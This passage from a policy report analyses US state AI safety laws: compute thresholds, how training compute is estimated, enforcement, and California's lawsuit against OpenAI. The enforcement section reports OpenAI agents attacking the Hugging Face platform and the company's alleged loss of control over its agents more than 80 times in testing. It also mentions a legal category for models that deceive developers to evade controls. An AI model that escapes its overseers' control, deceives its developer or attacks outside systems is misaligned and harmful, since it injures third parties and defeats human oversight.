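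The state laws have no separate threshold for biological models, so they leave out some models that the order covered. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but only a hundredth of the states' threshold. Even a biological model above the states' threshold might not be covered, because the state laws apply to "foundation models", which SB 53 defines partly by the breadth of their training data and the generality of their output.

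Reports on computing clusters disappeared for a more practical reason. A cluster that trains a model for a Californian company might be in Texas or Norway, and a state cannot easily track clusters outside its borders. As a substitute, SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. SB 53 dropped this requirement, and neither New York nor Illinois revived it.

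### Which models exceed 10^26 operations

A common estimate is that training takes six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of one. About two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need:

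6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is 10 percent below the threshold, so the state laws would not cover the model. If the developer trained the model on 17 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 operations and the laws would apply. The extra text would probably make little difference to how dangerous the model was.

SB 53 also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, toward the threshold. If the developer of the 15-trillion-token model used another 1.1 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, that model would also cross the threshold.

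Many large models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the estimate. If the same model used 50 billion of its 1 trillion parameters on each token, training would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and reported a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's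 largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed the threshold.

If at least one of its models qualifies as a frontier model, Anthropic remains a frontier developer and must still publish a framework and follow it. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. On a plain reading, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models in California without a transparency report, and an incident involving one of them might not have to be reported. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for developers that would prefer not to.

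Outsiders would struggle to notice the gap because the transparency report does not have to disclose how much computation a model took. A regulator who suspected a company of skipping a required report would first have to find out whether the model was big enough to need one.

The federal duty used the same compute threshold, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule, training runs for most of the 2026 Claude models would not have triggered it. The threshold has become less useful because developers now get more from the same amount of computation, and Kaplan credits such progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

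States could lower the threshold, but they would then cover more models that nobody considers dangerous. New York's original bill instead covered some smaller models that a developer made by training them on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation. Hochul's rewrite followed California's definition, which does not single out distilled models.

Regulators could also measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories set common limits partly by "loss", a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can miss abilities that a model gains from that training. Loss also can't be measured until the model exists.

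California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

### Enforcement and California's suit against OpenAI

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI released the model without them. In Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), the company replied that it had to apply those safeguards only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

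The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, because they can write vague rules that are easier to follow. An auditor might have established what OpenAI did, but would not have resolved the disagreement over its framework's meaning. California does not appear to have brought a case over the model, or any other public case under SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A summary of the alleged violations in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists nuisance and unfair or deceptive acts. The suit therefore seems to rest on laws much older than SB 53.

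Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

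SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be one reason to use older laws. California counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. Bonta could have tried another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but he would have had to prove that the behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk and that the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

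Parts of Bonta's case resemble duties in SB 53. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public and ignored its own policies. But the older laws are more flexible. They apply to models of any size, and they let a judge order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court might count a great many violations.

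If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, SB 53 did not give him the information he most needed. Under the act, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, not directly to the attorney general. In Illinois, they will go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

Four advocacy groups had filed a separate suit a few days before Bonta filed his. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition over similar losses of control. The groups could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it against developers. The Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue, but they must show that they lost money or property, which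 may be hard for an advocacy group if no AI agent has hacked it.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

Critics who find these laws too weak object mainly that a company can satisfy them without running any particular test. No state can block a release because test results are bad or missing. The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul announced a reduction to $1 million and $3 million, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cap of $1 million per violation.

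A company might obey for reasons other than the fine. If a court found that it had lied about catastrophic risk, the loss of customers and political goodwill would hurt it more than the fine would. That threat works best on companies with a reputation for safety, which are probably the least likely to lie.

Levi and colleagues raise the opposite concern about Illinois, that developers will face a patchwork of state rules. So far the differences between states are small. A developer can publish one framework and one report per model for all three states, and it can meet each state's ordinary deadline by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The leading companies wrote such frameworks before any state required them. Most of the extra cost comes from Illinois's audits, which no developer has yet had to pay for.

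The compliance burden could grow if New York's new office interprets the shared wording differently from California or adds requirements, or if other states copy the template with changes. The objection that a few states are setting terms for the whole country is strongest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, where federal agencies have secret intelligence that the states lack.

Developers might challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech, as xAI did in Colorado. Their assessments of catastrophic risk are the most likely target because they involve judgment as well as facts. California has an advantage because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security details and choose most of what their frameworks contain.

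SB 53 also lets the federal government resume part of this oversight without a dispute over preemption. If a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate it, and developers can follow that rule instead. The incident reporting that the White House announced in October 2026 would be an obvious candidate if officials turned it into a written rule with deadlines.
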